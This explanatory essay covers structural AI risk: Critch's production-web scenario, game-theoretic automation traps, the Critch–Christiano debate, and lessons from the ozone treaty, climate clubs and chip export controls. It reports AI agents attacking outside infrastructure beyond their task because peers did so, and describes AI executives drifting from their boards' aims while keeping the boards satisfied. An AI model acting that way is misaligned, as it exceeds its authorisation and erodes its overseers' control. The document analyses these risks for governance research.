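# Lessons for structural AI risk from ozone, climate, fisheries, finance and antitrust

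## How harm can sustain itself without anyone directing it

Structural risk comes from the incentives and arrangements around a technology rather than from a single accident or malicious user. For example, a fishing fleet can deplete a sea even though every captain would prefer plentiful fish, and depositors can bring down a sound bank because each fears that the others will withdraw first. In such cases, many actors respond sensibly to their circumstances but together cause harm, and removing any one of them changes little. Governments have tried to check such processes in at least five fields, with mixed results: the ozone layer, the climate, fisheries, financial stability and antitrust (the law that limits what firms may do to gain or keep market power). Some artificial intelligence researchers study these fields because they suspect that competition among AI developers, and among the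 firms and states that use AI, follows the same pattern.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The term "structural risk" entered AI policy through *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), a short essay by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They observed that analysts sorted the dangers of AI into two categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people who use a system to do harm, for instance with a forged video meant to disrupt politics. Accidents cover systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies like ethics rules for engineers or punishment for the culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to consider earlier causes as well, and suggested that after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than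 what set it off.

Their best example is a 2018 death that looked like an accident. An Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but less pressure on them would have helped too.

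The influence also runs the other way, from the technology to the pressures. If AI lets one state track another's missiles and submarines, even a defensively minded government has more reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the war that follows need not involve a single AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced leaders into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization. (Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered.)

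Later work categorizes AI risks differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides them into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and reserves "systemic" for harms where responsibility spreads over many actors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over three rounds. Competition among developers and states, which is part of systemic risk, tied for the highest mean severity, 3.49 out of 5. The panel gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody added safeguards. These figures are expert judgments rather than observed frequencies, and the bar for "catastrophic" is fairly low (a loss of more than $100 billion qualifies). Competition was not among the five risks that the panel still put above 10% when it assumed pragmatic safeguards, so the experts apparently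 think institutions can reduce the risk.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same end whichever agents carry out the steps. A shorter name for them is "agentless processes". His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. The group keeps heading to the same restaurant even as different people take the lead. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one member out of it.

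His main illustration is a fictional scenario called the production web. Researchers publish a method that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies use it to build management assistants, which read a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do most of their work. Firms that hold back begin to fall behind, so they adopt it too. The most automated firms close deals fastest and come to trade mostly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management assistant. Within a few years, nearly all the human staff have left with generous payoffs.

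Banks are too slow for these firms, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can easily prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the firms no longer serve them, they rely on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Eventually resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, run out. (Other writers have since developed the middle of this story, the slow loss of human influence, under the name of gradual disempowerment.)

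Critch then varies the story, but it ends the same way each time. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, the banks automate and keep up, regulators demand detailed reports, and countries with loose rules boom until the strict ones relax theirs. In a fourth, software organizations trade in a new currency, and the world gets most of the way to that ending in about a year.

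In Critch's account, a control loop keeps the process on course by correcting deviations, as a thermostat does. A firm that automates less has higher costs and slower deals, so it loses orders to its rivals and then either catches up or shrinks. Either way, the average level of automation returns to its path. Replacing the leading firm would not change this, because the next leader would face the same pressure.

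The loop's strength depends on how much competition firms face, and the story overstates this, since large firms with loyal customers or protected markets can stay inefficient for a long time. Its opening steps, in which engineers are the first to be replaced, have held up better. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, note that one coding agent, in use at Goldman Sachs and Infosys, lets a senior engineer do the work of a team of five. They also cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and whose chief executive predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. These examples support the first paragraph of the story but provide little evidence for the last.

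### Three games

The term "competitive pressure" covers several situations that call for different remedies. Game theory distinguishes them by what each actor gains from each choice, given what the others choose.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas supply a prisoner's dilemma about AI itself. Their worry is that firms which replace workers also get rid of customers. Take two firms and some easy numbers. A task costs 4 in wages or 1 if AI does it, so automating saves 3. Suppose the dismissed worker finds no other job and used to spend the whole wage on the two firms' goods. Sales then drop by 4, and since the firms share the market equally, each loses 2. The firm that automated is up by 1 and its rival is down by 2. If both automate, each saves 3 and loses 4. (In each cell firm A's result comes first.)

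| | B keeps its workers | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its workers** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **A automates** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it automates. The same holds for B, so both automate and each gets −1, when each would have had 0 if neither had automated.

Adding firms makes it worse. With $N$ firms in the market, the one that automates bears only $1/N$ of the lost sales, so the temptation grows while the loss from everyone giving in stays at 1 each. In the full model each further task is harder to automate than the one before, and the gap between the share of tasks that firms automate and the share that would maximize their joint profit is

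$$\frac{\ell\,(1-1/N)}{k}$$

where $\ell$ is the sales lost per automated task and $k$ measures how steeply the difficulty rises. A monopolist ($N=1$) has no gap, because it bears the whole loss itself. Foresight does not help, since every firm in the model already sees the whole picture. A promise of restraint fails too, because breaking it pays whatever the others do. A tax equal to the damage that a firm passes on to its rivals does work: in the table that is 2 per task, which turns the gain of 1 into a loss of 1.

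This result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that firms interact only once, whereas real firms interact repeatedly and can punish a rival that stops cooperating. The second is that dismissed workers do not replace their lost wages. If they quickly find equal pay elsewhere, $\ell$ is zero and the trap disappears.

A common-pool resource is something that many can draw on, that is hard to fence off, and that shrinks as people use it. Imagine ten boats on one fishing ground. Fishing hard earns a boat 3 extra now and costs the fleet 10 in future catch, or 1 per boat. One boat's result then depends on how many of the other nine fish hard:

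| | None of the others | Four of them | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This boat fishes lightly** | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| **This boat fishes hard** | +2 | −2 | −7 |

Fishing hard raises a boat's payoff by 2 whatever the other boats do, but when every boat does it, each ends with a payoff of −7, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Other boats can also catch the fish that a careful captain leaves in the water, which partly undoes the captain's restraint.

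In a coordination game, by contrast, each actor wants to do what enough others do. Two depositors have money in a bank that is sound as long as they do not both panic:

| | B stays | B withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A withdraws** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Depositor A does best to stay if depositor B stays, and to run if B runs. Both outcomes sustain themselves, and which one occurs depends on what the depositors expect of each other. A believable guarantee can therefore prevent the run at little cost. The same reassurance would change nothing in the automation game, because a firm that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by automating.

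Of the five historical fields, climate comes closest to a prisoner's dilemma, because each of nearly two hundred countries pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with all the others. Ozone started out similar, but with far fewer producers. Fisheries are the textbook example of a common-pool resource. Bank runs are coordination games. The risk-taking in good years that makes banks fragile looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, since a cautious bank loses business to one that takes more risk.

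Antitrust differs from the other fields because the law's task is to keep a prisoner's dilemma going. Firms that sell the same product each gain by undercutting the others on price, but all would earn more if nobody did. Sometimes they escape the dilemma by agreement or through tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by watching and responding to each other without any agreement. Their customers then pay more.

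The right remedy for an AI race depends on what a developer would do if it were sure its rivals had slowed down. A developer that would slow down too is in a coordination game and needs reliable information about its rivals, while one that would race ahead anyway needs a penalty to deter it. In formal models of racing, the outcome depends on these payoffs.

### A test, and why it gives answers by degree

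Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, changing one agent's behavior would barely change the level of risk. This can serve as a test, in which one actor is removed, in fact or in thought, to see whether another takes its place. The result can be measured as the share of the missing actor's contribution that the others make up, which is near zero for a lone forger whom nobody would replace and may be close to 100% for a boat on an open fishing ground.

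Most cases fall in between. Another engineer at Uber, under the same pressure, might well have switched off the brake, but a stubborn one might have refused. The answer also depends on how large the removed part is and how long one waits. If one AI developer closed, its customers and staff would probably move to its rivals within months, but if the maker of a chip that all developers need closed, the whole field might slow for years. The same industry can look agentless at one level but not at another, and a regulator would want to intervene where replacement is slow.

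In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) treat structure as a perspective on any risk, not as a separate class of risks. For example, researchers trying to build a reputation may release a language model that a propagandist then uses, so incentives and malice both contribute. Clarke later described the usual case as a complicated mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives. It follows that "what share of AI risk is structural?" has no good answer, but one can ask how much changing incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other uses of the same effort.

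### Would loyal machines bargain their way out?

Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), wrote a long reply to Critch's story. He agreed that competition makes firms produce and invest a great deal, but did not see why it should take wealth from their owners. He argued that an AI chief executive that served its shareholders would automate and trade like its competitors, and hand over the proceeds when the shareholders asked. If it saw a catastrophe coming, it would warn its board, and the firms' boards would have every reason to seek a deal with one another. He read the story as an ordinary alignment failure, in which the AI systems do not serve the people who deployed them.

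He also doubted that competition works fast enough. Suppose the average investor reinvests 99% of income and a more humane one reinvests 95%, spending the rest on people. By the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold, Christiano estimated, the humane investor's share of it will have fallen by about half. (If wealth grows in simple proportion to the share reinvested, the fall is nearer a third, which only helps him.)

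Critch described how competition could lead boards to oversee their AI executives less. At first the AI executive reports often and the board corrects it. But meetings take time, and rivals that hold fewer of them move faster, so the board keeps reducing the check-ins, even when the executive warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board wishes they would all stop cutting back, but a board that stopped alone would fall behind. They have no agreement to stop together, and Critch noted that antitrust law is one obstacle to making one. The boards therefore give up some alignment for speed. Even small shortfalls add up, because a system that gets 99.99% of its decisions right will get about a hundred wrong in a million.

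Christiano was not persuaded. He considered an executive that keeps its board satisfied while moving away from what the board wants a central example of misalignment, which better alignment would fix. He also pressed Critch to explain why ruthless firms would win. Critch thought that the production-minded parts of rival societies would cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for a concrete example, arguing that an American manufacturer would lose by giving its know-how to a Chinese one. Critch never worked out an example in detail.

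Carl Shulman, arguing on Christiano's side, noted that a handful of states control most of the world economy and can coerce the firms inside their borders. He expected that if honest AI advisers told those states' leaders that they were about to die, the response would be more like the avoidance of nuclear war than like climate policy.

Christiano was right that the story does not explain why owners who can still give orders stop receiving the goods. But Critch's reply weakens the assumption behind this objection. Oversight takes time, and competition affects how much of it there is, so one cannot fix the level of alignment first and ask about competition afterwards. Neither man had a model or data in 2021, and they disagreed less than it seemed. Both thought that better alignment and better coordination would each reduce the danger, and much of their disagreement was over which of the two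 an additional researcher should work on.

In the automation game above, an AI adviser perfectly loyal to its own firm would recommend automating, and the owners who followed such advice would all end up poorer. So loyal agents may fail to negotiate a way out when each firm can profit by breaking the agreement and nobody enforces it. The model does not refute Shulman's point, because a government could impose the tax, and the owners lose profit, not their lives.

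Experiments partly support the same conclusion. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews several. Shen and colleagues built organizations out of models trained to follow the same written principles. These organizations met business goals better than single models did but scored worse on ethics. De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity can lead a population of agents to adopt the opposite of the position its members hold by default. Christiano's question was about perfectly aligned agents, however, and Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

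A recent incident fits Critch's view and Christiano's equally well. During an intrusion by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, one agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond its task but continued, giving "peers doing it" as one reason. Critch could cite the influence of those peers. The evaluation group METR called it a misalignment incident, as Christiano would have.

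All this supports a modest version of Critch's claim, that good conduct by each system does not guarantee good conduct by the group. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly concludes that competitive pressure can favor cooperation under certain conditions, but that spreading capability over many agents does not by itself guarantee it. Nobody has yet shown that competition would lead loyal AI systems to catastrophe despite the objections of every owner and government.

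### Reading the historical cases

Shulman's contrast between nuclear war and the climate is a claim about how people respond when they notice a shared danger, and there is a historical record of such responses. Here, checking a process means reducing its harm below what would otherwise have occurred, even if some harm continues. A quota that halves overfishing meets this definition, but a treaty signed by countries that were about to stop a harmful practice anyway does not, even if the harm ends.

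It is hard to tell what a rule achieved because nobody observes what would have happened without it. There are many fisheries and banks, so researchers can compare those under a rule with those outside it. But there is only one ozone layer and one climate, so estimates of a treaty's effect on them rely on models of a world without the treaty.

Famous successes are also a biased sample. Zwetsloot and Dafoe close their essay with two treaties that held off the dangers of a technology, at least for a while. These are the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. People keep citing the ozone treaty, but it would be a mistake to learn from it alone. Suppose governments had tried trade penalties in forty disputes and succeeded in four. Someone who read only about those four would find penalties in every success and conclude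 that penalties work. There is also some bias in the other direction, because a measure that stops a harm early leaves no disaster to write about.

The comparison is also limited because people survived the failures in all five fields. After fish stocks collapsed and banks failed, governments rewrote the rules. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "existential" for harms from which humanity could never recover, and nobody could rewrite the rules after one of those. The historical record is a better guide to AI harms that build up slowly or strike repeatedly on a smaller scale.

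Zwetsloot and Dafoe say a working norm requires a sufficiently shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish those who cross them. They add that meeting all four conditions does not guarantee success. Conditions like these are more credible if they were present in the cases that went well and missing from those that went badly. Ozone and climate are the most useful pair for this comparison because many of the same governments negotiated both within about a decade and got very different results.

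## Making it costly to stay outside: trade restrictions in the ozone treaty and in climate policy

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up and destroy this ozone. Giving up CFCs posed much the same dilemma as cutting carbon emissions. But the governments that agreed to cut CFCs in Montreal in 1987 also agreed to stop trading in them with any country that stayed out of the treaty, a rule that no climate treaty contains.

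### The Montreal Protocol and its results

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. It first covered CFCs and halons, which are used to put out fires. Each country has a limit for each substance, usually a share of its own past consumption, and the limit falls in steps. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) gives the schedule for the pesticide methyl bromide. Rich countries had to return to their 1991 consumption by 1995, cut to half that level by 2001 and stop in 2005. Developing countries had until 2015 to stop. Governments have amended the treaty five times, most recently at Kigali in 2016, when they added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate.

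Every member of the United Nations has joined the ozone treaty. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers it, said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer recovers much more slowly, because the gases last for decades. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Those dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the NOAA Chemical Sciences Laboratory's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

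The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992 (WMO 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. One of the scientists involved estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 10 to 20%) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at the level they were in 2000.

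The treaty's larger effect was to prevent further damage. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a "world avoided", in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. This figure probably overstates what the treaty achieved, since the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and others might have acted without a treaty. CFCs also trap heat, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) cites an estimate that the original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

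The ozone treaty did not prevent all leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places or forms that the restriction does not cover. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. They found that this exempt use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

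### The ban and the entry clause

From 1990, Article 4 of the Protocol banned members from importing CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 it banned them from exporting CFCs to non-members. The ban then spread to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Members also promised to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, but dropped the idea because customs officers could not identify such goods.

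A country outside the treaty therefore lost its supply of CFCs if it had no factory, and lost most of its customers if it had one. The trade ban also discouraged chemical companies from moving production to such countries and shipping the output back. A country could escape the ban without joining if it met the treaty's limits and reported its data.

Under a separate clause, the treaty would bind nobody until at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. No country would therefore be obliged to make cuts alone. When the treaty took effect in 1989, countries making up most of the world market had already committed to its ban on trade with non-members.

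### When joining pays

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives a simple model of why such a ban might work. The model has $N$ identical countries. A country that joins the agreement cuts its emissions, trades freely with other members and puts a tariff on imports from non-members. Non-members do not cut their emissions and, in the first version of the model, do not retaliate against the tariffs.

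When one country cuts its emissions, every country, including that one, gains $\beta$. A country that does not cut saves $\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, each country gains $\alpha-\beta$ by free riding. But all $N$ countries are better off if everyone cuts than if no one does, because $N\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$.

A country's payoff from trade with a single partner depends on who has a tariff. The country gets $b$ if neither side has one and $c$ if both do. If only one side has a tariff, that side gets $a$ and the other gets $d$. Since $a>b>c>d$, a country gains from a tariff if its partner doesn't retaliate, but a trade war leaves both worse off than free trade.

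Suppose that $k$ other countries have joined. A further country then gets

$$\text{inside: } \beta(k+1)+bk+a(N-k-1)$$

$$\text{outside: } \alpha+\beta k+dk+b(N-k-1)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of joining:

$$-(\alpha-\beta)+(b-d)\,k+(a-b)(N-1-k)$$

The first term is the free ride that the country gives up. The second is the harm it avoids, because $k$ members no longer tax its goods. The third is what it earns by taxing the countries still outside. Joining pays when the sum is positive, and the sum is zero at

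$$k^{*}=\frac{(\alpha-\beta)-(a-b)(N-1)}{(b-d)-(a-b)}$$

Suppose there are ten countries and free riding is worth 3 to each. A one-sided tariff earns the country imposing it 0.1 per partner and costs the country facing it 0.6 per partner. The participation threshold is then $k^{*}=(3-0.9)/(0.6-0.1)=4.2$, so a country does better by joining once five others have joined.

| Others already in | Free ride given up | Tariffs avoided | Earned from tariffs | Advantage of joining |
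|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | +0.9 | −2.1 |
| 4 | −3 | +2.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 5 | −3 | +3.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 9 | −3 | +5.4 | 0 | +2.4 |

Without tariffs, the last column would be −3 in every row, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Tariffs turn this into a coordination game, in which no country gains by joining alone or by leaving when all the others are members. Once all ten have joined, none pays a tariff, so the penalty costs nothing if it brings everyone in.

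Different numbers produce different games. If free riding were worth 6, no country would join, since the most it could save in tariffs is 5.4. If free riding were worth only 0.5, every country would join whatever the rest did. In a middle case, where the tariff earns its user a lot and hurts its target little, some countries join and others stay out for good.

Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the Montreal Protocol as a coordination game, in which countries want to join only once enough others have. In their account, the treaty's entry-into-force clause solved the problem of getting the first countries to join. Countries promise to make cuts and impose tariffs only if a required number of others promise the same, and that number is set high enough that the remaining countries will then want to join too. A country loses nothing by signing an agreement that never takes effect. If the agreement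 does take effect, it is self-enforcing, because members keep to it out of their own interest without a higher authority to compel them.

### Retaliation

A country that suffers a tariff normally does best to answer with one of its own. Each member then gets $c$ rather than $a$ from its trade with an outsider, and each outsider gets $c$ rather than $d$ from its trade with a member. The threshold becomes

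$$\hat{k}=\frac{N-1}{2}+\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2(b-c)}$$

If each side in the example loses 0.5 per partner in a trade war, the threshold rises from 4.2 to 7.5, so a country gains by joining only if at least eight of the nine others are inside. The first country to join now loses 7.5 rather than 2.1, because it fights a trade war with all nine others. If each side lost only 0.3 per partner, no country would ever gain by joining, because nine partners could impose a loss of at most 2.7 on a country that gains 3 by free riding.

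When countries can retaliate, the threshold for joining is always more than half of the other countries. A government that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining will therefore stay out, even though it would prefer that all countries join. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that tying trade to a public good is risky at best.

The ozone treaty may have avoided much of this problem because of its narrow scope and the size of its first members. It restricted trade only in one family of chemicals and the products that contained them, so a country that objected had little reason to start a wider trade war. The United States, Japan and most of Western Europe were members from the beginning. The model leaves out the effect of members' size because all its countries are the same size.

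### Did the ban bring countries in?

Universal membership does not show that the ban worked. The ban applied equally to all countries outside the treaty, so researchers have to infer its effect from which countries joined and when.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used ratification dates to infer how governments' decisions to join affected one another. In his model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and the benefit of membership grows over time. Ratifications bunch together if members' choices make joining more attractive to the rest, and spread out if they make free riding more attractive. Barrett and Dannenberg summarize the result as showing that early ratifications caused later ones because of the trade restriction. This is the best evidence that the threshold mechanism operated in practice. The result still depends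 on separating the influence of other members from events that affected every government at once, such as alarming new measurements or a fall in the price of substitutes, and a benefit that grows smoothly over time captures those events only roughly.

Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) studied countries' decisions to ratify the ozone treaty and rejected free riding as the motive of those that did not. That finding is consistent with the trade ban having removed the reward for free riding, as it was meant to. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that free riding offered little reward in the first place. American officials calculated in the 1980s that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, because avoiding skin cancers was worth far more than the cuts would cost. The ban was not enough for China and India, which joined only after richer members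 agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs.

Later amendments offer a better comparison, because some countries had extra trade at stake and others did not. Lundberg and colleagues identified 44 regional trade agreements that require members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Protocol. Countries in these agreements ratified the amendments sooner, but so did countries in trade agreements without such clauses, which the economists attribute to a wish not to endanger the gains from trade. Whether a country could enforce the clauses through the trade agreement's own dispute procedure made little difference to the use of these chemicals. Governments that accept ozone clauses may already be keener on the treaty, which could explain some of the difference in ratification.

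The same comparison also showed that freer trade raised the use of ozone-depleting substances, mostly in countries that had been well below their limits and stayed within them. The ozone clauses offset much of this increase. But trade agreements also sped up the move to HFCs, which the treaty did not yet limit, and the clauses had no effect on that shift.

### An experiment with 600 students

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested their model in the laboratory. They recruited 600 students at two German universities and put them in groups of five. In each of 25 rounds, each student handed in either a red card, which benefited the whole group, or a black card, which did not. In the plain game, handing in a black card always earned a student 3 tokens more than handing in a red one. In the linked game, a student also lost the trade payoff with anyone who chose a different card, as in a trade war.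 The researchers left trade and climate out of the instructions and paid students 4 cents per token.

After five rounds of the plain game, each group voted four times on which game to play next, with five rounds after each vote. Under the unilateral rule, one vote was enough to impose the linked game on everyone. Under the multilateral rule, linking needed the threshold number of votes, and those who voted for it then had to play red. The gains from trade also varied, so that playing red was profitable once three others did so when gains were high, but only if all four others did when gains were low.

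| | Unilateral rule | Multilateral rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Low gains from trade** | | |
| Groups that linked after the first vote | 100% | 40% |
| Groups that linked after the last vote | 75% | 75% |
| Red cards in linked groups, last phase | 72% | 100% |
| **High gains from trade** | | |
| Groups that linked after the first vote | 80% | 50% |
| Groups that linked after the last vote | 80% | 95% |
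| Red cards in linked groups, last phase | 94% | 99% |

The unilateral rule led groups to try linking sooner, but they often failed to coordinate. When the gains from trade were low, fewer than half the groups under that rule succeeded. In 15 of 18 cases, groups that failed at the linked game either kept failing or gave up on it. Groups that were slow to link under the multilateral rule had lost less, and many linked later. Students earned more under the multilateral rule when the gains from trade were low, but the choice of rule made no significant difference to average earnings when the gains were high.

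Other groups voted under the same majority rules but without any commitment to play red. They did no better than groups under the unilateral rule, so the advantage came from the commitment, not from learning how many students favored linking. The treaty's entry clause also creates a commitment, because a ratification becomes legally binding once the clause is met.

The experiment used students playing for about €20, who differ greatly from governments, and it gave every player equal power. The plain game also assumed free trade, so it could not show how a failed attempt at linking might damage trade in other goods. The experiment does show that people can fail to coordinate even when they would all gain from it and can see the payoffs.

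### Climate clubs and the European carbon charge

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club, whose members would adopt a common carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, not only on carbon-intensive goods. He calculated that quite small tariffs could support a large club if the carbon price was moderate. His results ranged from full membership to none, depending on the carbon price and the tariff.

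Barrett and Dannenberg question two parts of Nordhaus's model. Nordhaus assumed that all countries would first agree not to retaliate against tariffs, but Barrett and Dannenberg see no reason for a country to keep that promise once it faces them. His computer program also selected the outcome. When it found that every country joined the club, readers cannot tell whether countries would join regardless of the others or only if they expected the rest to join. In the second case, it could also happen that no country joins.

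Retaliation weakened an early European attempt at such a measure. In 2012 the European Union began charging foreign airlines for the carbon from flights to and from its airports. China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the US Congress passed a law that allowed the government to forbid American airlines to pay. The EU suspended the charge on intercontinental flights before the end of the year.

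The European Union's present measure, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, is more modest than a climate club. Since January 2026 it has put a carbon charge on imports of iron, steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity, tied to the price that European producers pay for emissions permits. Importers will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027. The charge begins low, because European producers still get many permits free, and reaches its full level in 2034. At that point, if permits were priced at €80, an importer would owe €160 on a ton of steel whose production emitted two tons of carbon dioxide. Importers can deduct any carbon price that the producer has already paid at home.

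That deduction gives foreign governments a reason to act, since a government that taxes its own steelmakers keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. But the incentive is limited, because a country that sells Europe a tenth of its steel can send the output of its cleanest mills there and change nothing else. In the model's terms, the charge makes $b-d$ small because it covers only a few goods, and only the share exported to Europe. Its main purpose is to stop leakage from Europe's own scheme, which happens when factories move to places without a carbon price. Barrett and Dannenberg cite some evidence of leakage, a study by Aichele and Felbermayr that found it under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of only some countries.

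Even this mild measure has met resistance. Russia opened a dispute over it at the World Trade Organization in 2025. Unilateral trade restrictions were also a disputed agenda item at that year's UN climate conference in Brazil, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025年ベレン気候変動会議のサマリー* (2026). The Brazilian hosts moved the item into private consultations, which contributed to the conference's main decision. A year later in Turkey, governments failed to agree on a proposed "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Barrett and Dannenberg point out that a climate conference decision to use tariffs would not be legally binding. It would therefore resemble the vote without commitment, which did not help their students.

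### Chips, cloud services and markets

The supply of advanced AI chips looks like a promising source of the same leverage. One Dutch company, ASML, sells all the machines that print the finest circuits, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips, and the American company Nvidia designs a large share of them. A country cut off from all three would find it hard to train the largest models. In the model, this makes $b-d$ large, probably larger than for CFCs, which any competent chemical industry could make.

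The United States has used this position since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A country could end the Montreal ban by joining the treaty or meeting its limits, but China has no AI safety agreement that it could join to get the chips. A penalty that a country suffers whatever it does gives it no reason to restrain its AI development. When the US government said in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, it asked for a quarter of the revenue but no safety measures. The controls may slow a rival down, but that is a different aim from bringing it into an agreement.

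China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and suspended the controls for a year after the United States suspended a restriction of its own. In the model with retaliation, joint restraint between two countries can last only if $b-c$ exceeds $\alpha-\beta$, meaning that the trade at stake must be worth more to each country than the lead it would gain by racing while the other held back. That condition probably fails if both governments believe that AI will determine which of them is more powerful. A country also cannot threaten to withhold chips that its export controls already block.

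Trade restrictions look more promising against countries other than the United States and China. If those two agreed on limits and the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan joined them, the group would control nearly all the chips and the machines that make them. An outside country that wanted to host unrestricted training would have little to retaliate with. The ozone treaty could take effect only once enough countries had joined and their combined consumption was large enough, so it needed the largest users. An AI agreement might similarly require members to hold a set share of the world's compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. If either the United States or China stayed out, developers could move there, and it could supply other countries outside the agreement.

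Cloud services could make the penalty easier to adjust. A company cannot easily take back a chip it has sold, while a cloud provider can end a customer's access the same day and restore it later. The provider can also see roughly how much computing the customer does. However, customers can hide behind subsidiaries, and Chinese companies have rented restricted chips in data centers outside China, so the provider would have to know who its customers really are.

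Control over market access gives weaker leverage. The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere that sell their models in Europe, so it targets products, like the carbon charge. A developer can follow the rules for what it sells there and train as it likes elsewhere, or leave the market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty. This kind of pressure mostly doesn't reach risks that arise during training, before there is a product.

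Downloadable models, often called open-weight models, are the hardest to cover with a trade ban. Smugglers created a black market in CFCs even though the cylinders took up space and eventually ran out. Model files are harder to control, because anyone can copy them without limit and the copies cannot be recalled. Several strong open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, so an agreement that denied outsiders access to its members' models would put little pressure on them as long as someone kept publishing comparable ones. A ban on services that use a forbidden model would face the same problem that defeated the ban on goods made with CFCs, because a customer usually cannot tell which model produced a piece of text or code.

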